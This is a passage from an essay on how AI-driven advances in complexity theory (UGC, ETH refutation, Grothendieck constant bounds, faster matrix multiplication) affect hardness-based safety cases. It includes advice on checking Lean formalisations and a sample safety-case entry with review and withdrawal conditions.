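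This has happened in milder forms. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that some of OpenAI's formalisations appear to prove weaker statements than those in the papers, or only parts of them. A few also had technical faults that were easy to fix.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what to check, using a smaller release from August 2026. For a hardness bound, the checks are as follows.

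1. Read the formal statement together with every definition it uses. A statement about the zeta function can be nine lines long because it uses a standard definition from the library. A hardness theorem also needs definitions of an algorithm, polynomial time and a reduction, and a mistake in any of them can make it trivial.
2. Check the order of "for every" and "there is". "Vertex cover is NP-hard to approximate within every fixed ratio below 2" is a new result. "There is a fixed ratio above 1 within which it is NP-hard" has been known since the PCP theorem.
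3. List the axioms. An author can add an unproved lemma as an axiom, or use the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step with a warning.
4. Run the proof through an independent checker, in case the first one has a bug.

The August release listed its twelve main statements in one file, with the axioms each one uses. A reader could check the translation by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages of proof.

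### Which side of the gap moved

If the harm threshold is in the open range, a better algorithm can put it in the achieved range, and a stronger lower bound can put it in the excluded range. The table sorts 17 of the problems discussed so far by what improved in 2025 and 2026. Each problem counts once, even if several papers improved it.

| What improved | Problems |
|---|---|
| Lower bound only (10) | Max-Cut, Max-4-Cut, vertex cover, Min-UnCut, general sparsest cut, Max-SAT with mixed clause lengths, closest vector, nearest codeword, Steiner tree in high-dimensional space, travelling salesman with distances 1 and 2 |
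| Algorithm only (4) | Asymmetric travelling salesman, graphic travelling salesman, k-median, shortest superstring |
| Both (3) | Metric travelling salesman, colouring 3-colourable networks, the Grothendieck problem (described below) |

Lower bounds improved for 13 problems and algorithms for seven. These improvements weren't all independent, because at least five of the lower bounds came from the UGC proof or from OpenAI's direct proofs of its consequences. They also ranged in size from a reduction of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ for the metric travelling salesman problem to an increase from √2 to 2 for vertex cover.

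The proportion is different outside approximation. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, about 22 give better algorithms or simulations and about 12 prove limits. One of the better algorithms schedules jobs on three identical machines in polynomial time, presumably in the version where all jobs are equally long and some must wait for others. Garey and Johnson listed that version in 1979 among the problems that nobody could prove either easy or NP-hard.

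A gap can also widen. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would remove the strongest lower bounds for densest k-subgraph without necessarily improving any algorithm for it.

### AlphaEvolve's search for better reductions

In Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, and the system uses an automatic score to choose which versions to keep. Nagda and colleagues used it in 2025 to search for gadgets, the small structures that represent equations in a hardness proof. One of their targets was Max-4-Cut, the task of dividing a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups.

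A gadget for Max-4-Cut is a small network whose best division should cut many more links when the equation holds than when it fails. The larger this difference, the stronger the bound. Checking a gadget means finding its best division in every case. Fifteen nodes can be divided in 4¹⁵ ways, about a billion, so checking limits the size of the gadgets that a search can consider. Nagda and colleagues therefore also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checking program, which let them explore larger gadgets.

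The search lowered the limit for Max-4-Cut from 98.83% of the optimum to 98.7%. For Max-3-Cut, it lowered the best limit given by this type of proof from 98.53% to 96.49%.

Slow progress with one method is a poor guide to how long a gap will last if another method might apply. The best specialised algorithm for Max-4-Cut guarantees about 86%, and the search narrowed a gap of 13 percentage points by 0.13 points. Extrapolating from that would have suggested that the gap would last for decades. The UGC proof closed it thirteen months later, because Max-4-Cut is a constraint satisfaction problem and Raghavendra's theorem applies. The travelling salesman problem isn't a constraint satisfaction problem, and a gadget from the same search still gives the best known hardness bound for it.

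### The Grothendieck constant

In the Grothendieck problem, we are given a table of numbers and choose a sign, +1 or −1, for every row and column. We multiply each number by the signs of its row and column, and the goal is to maximize the total. The relaxed version replaces the signs with arrows of length 1, as in the Goemans-Williamson algorithm. The Grothendieck constant K is the integrality gap, the largest possible ratio of the relaxed optimum to the true one.

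Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that, under the UGC, K is also the best approximation ratio a fast algorithm can achieve. Since the UGC is now a theorem, the algorithm's ratio and the hardness bound meet at K, but nobody knows K's exact value. Raising the lower bound on K extends the range of ratios known to be out of reach, and reducing the upper bound extends the range known to be achievable.

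| Date | K is at least | K is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.6769 | 1.7822 |
| March 2026 | 10⁻¹² more | No change |
| June 2026 | No change | 10⁻⁵ less |
| August 2026 | 1.7135 | 1.7819 |

The upper bound of 1.7822 on Grothendieck's constant dates from 1977, when Krivine conjectured that it was the exact value. In 2011, others proved that the constant is smaller, but by an amount too small to be worth calculating. The lower bound did not improve until March 2026. Heilman's *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) raised it by about 10⁻²⁶, and Jones and Malavolta's *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) raised it by 10⁻¹². In June, Heilman's *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) and Li, Saha and colleagues' *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵* (2026) independently lowered the upper bound by about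 10⁻⁵.

In August, *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap by about a third, almost entirely by raising the lower bound. Earlier researchers had tried to build tables with an especially large ratio. Saha and colleagues instead proved a limit on every method of turning arrows into signs.

If the angle between two arrows has cosine t, such a method gives them signs whose product averages

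(2/π) × (b₁t + b₃t³ + …),

where b₁ and b₃ depend on the method. If only the first term were present, the total would shrink by the same factor, 2b₁/π, for every table, and the approximation ratio would be π/(2b₁). The other terms spoil this, and cancelling them costs part of the total. A random hyperplane has b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6. Saha and colleagues proved that every method satisfies

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

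So b₃ can be zero only if b₁ is at most 11/12. Raising b₁ further introduces a cubic term, and cancelling that term loses more than the larger b₁ gains. Therefore no method can have a ratio below π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11, or about 1.7136. Naor and Regev showed in 2014 that mixtures of such methods can have ratios arbitrarily close to K, so K is also at least 6π/11.

A month later the same thing happened to the version with complex numbers. *Sharper Bounds for the Complex Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) raised the lower bound from 1.338, set in 1984, to 1.4. The upper bound, which had not changed since 1987, fell by only 0.00001, to 1.4049. Together the two changes closed 93% of the gap.

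AI's role in this work grew quickly. In March, Heilman used ChatGPT 5.2 for some supporting lemmas but wrote that many of its strategic suggestions were "of negative value". The August bounds came from a long collaboration between people and an AI research system that Saha and colleagues built.

### Long stability was weak evidence

Exact algorithms give a clearer test, because some of their records had barely improved in decades. In 1990 the fastest known method of multiplying two n × n matrices took about n^2.3755 steps. By 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.3712. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a reduction 28 times as large as the earlier one.

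Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, shows what happened next for several other problems.

| Problem | Before | First AI result | By 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding three numbers with sum zero | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.0015) |
| Fourier transform of n numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.001) |

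These gains make little difference in practice. Even ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for finding three numbers that sum to zero saves less than half the steps on a list of a million. But the first improvement on each old record was tiny, and much larger ones followed within days. The lower bound on the Grothendieck constant followed the same pattern over five months. An assessor should therefore treat even a negligible improvement on an old record as a warning that larger ones may follow. This doesn't always happen. For example, the 3/2 approximation ratio for the metric travelling salesman problem has improved by only about 10⁻³⁰ since the first breakthrough in 2021.

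A common rule, popularised by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott in 1993, uses a thing's age to forecast how much longer it will last. It assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, so something that has lasted t years will last at least s more with probability t/(t + s). ETH was 27 years old in 2026, so the rule gives it a 1 in 28 chance of failing within a year. The conjecture about three numbers that sum to zero was 31 years old, which gives 1 in 32. The n³ method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes had been essentially the best for 64 years, which gives 1 in 65.

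If the three conjectures were independent, the chance of all of them failing within a year would be about 1 in 58,000. They all failed in the same month. The rule was unreliable here because it assumes the future will resemble the past, and the researchers and tools working on these problems had changed. Multiplying the probabilities was also wrong, because one new system was used to attack all three. A safety case that relies on three old conjectures may have much less protection than their combined age suggests.

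### Expert opinion and outcomes

William Gasarch polled theorists and others about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019. Gasarch's *The Third P =?* gives the results of the last poll, which had 124 respondents. According to the summary in Computational Complexity (2019), about 80% thought that P ≠ NP, as did 99% of those who, in Gasarch's judgement, had thought about it a lot. The question is still open, so nobody can yet check these answers.

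Opinion on the UGC was divided. The 2010 algorithm for unique games made some researchers doubt the conjecture, and the 2018 work behind the √2 bound for vertex cover made others more confident. ETH was much more widely accepted and used, but the UGC turned out to be true and ETH false.

These two cases show that wide use of an assumption is different from evidence for it, though they are too few to show that expert opinion is worthless. Researchers often adopt an assumption because it lets them prove things, and a paper that derives a lower bound from ETH doesn't test ETH. Experts have also misjudged what anyone could prove soon. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought OpenAI's result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction".

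P ≠ NP is a safer assumption than ETH was, because it is a weaker claim. But 99% is the share of a group that holds a view, not the probability that the view is right. Even if it were, the remaining 1% would be ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could still be too slow to use, so the practical risk is smaller than the chance that P = NP.

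### Setting the date and the conditions for withdrawal

How long a ceiling can last depends first on whether the harm threshold is in the open or the excluded range. In the open range, any serious attempt might find an algorithm that reaches it. As a rough illustration, if three new AI systems a year attempt the problem and each has a 6% chance of settling it (the rate of full solutions in OpenAI's release), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94³, or 17%, in the first year and 31% over two years. About a third of the improvements counted above were on the algorithm side, which suggests a chance of about 6% a year that the answer helps an attacker. This estimate may be too high, since different systems tend to fail on the same problems, or too low, since later systems will be better. Either way, a threshold in the open range shouldn't get an end date, because no ceiling exists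 there.

In the excluded range, a ceiling can fail only if the assumption is false, the proof is wrong, or the real task differs from the one in the theorem. The bound's age matters little here, since the ETH refutation removed the support for both old and new bounds.

The entry below applies this to the earlier example of choosing 100 accounts to spread a message, where the best choice would reach one million people and the harm threshold is 700,000.

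| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No fast algorithm guarantees 70% of the best reach with the same number of accounts |
| Instances | All networks with one-way links, in the independent cascade model |
| Bound | Guaranteeing more than 63.2% is NP-hard (Kempe and colleagues, using Feige's theorem) |
| Assumption | P ≠ NP, or a slightly stronger version for randomised algorithms |
| Best known algorithm | Greedy method, 63.2% |
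| Evidence about real networks | None from the theorem |
| Date checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Valid until | 5 March 2027, or the end of the deployment window if that is earlier |
| Void at once if | Someone proves P = NP or finds an error in the proof; any program reaches 700,000 people on the real network; the best reach turns out to be above about 1,107,000; an attacker can get 21 more accounts, or can choose accounts one at a time after seeing how far the message has spread |
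| Review early if | Someone refutes the Satisfiability Hypothesis; a new paper improves either side of the bound; a new AI system solves many more open problems than earlier ones |

The three-month review interval is a matter of judgement. With yearly reviews, a claim based on ETH could have stayed in force for almost a year after the refutation. Mathematicians alone can't monitor this entry, because most of the events that would void it concern the attacker or the network.

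News of a result may also come late. Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced its own, and both companies are still withholding their methods for attacking some widely used cryptography. An assessor should therefore ask the leading laboratories directly whether they know of any result that would void the entry. As with encryption, each review should also include a recent attempt by the strongest available AI system to break the claim, since an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and an attacker can afford one too.
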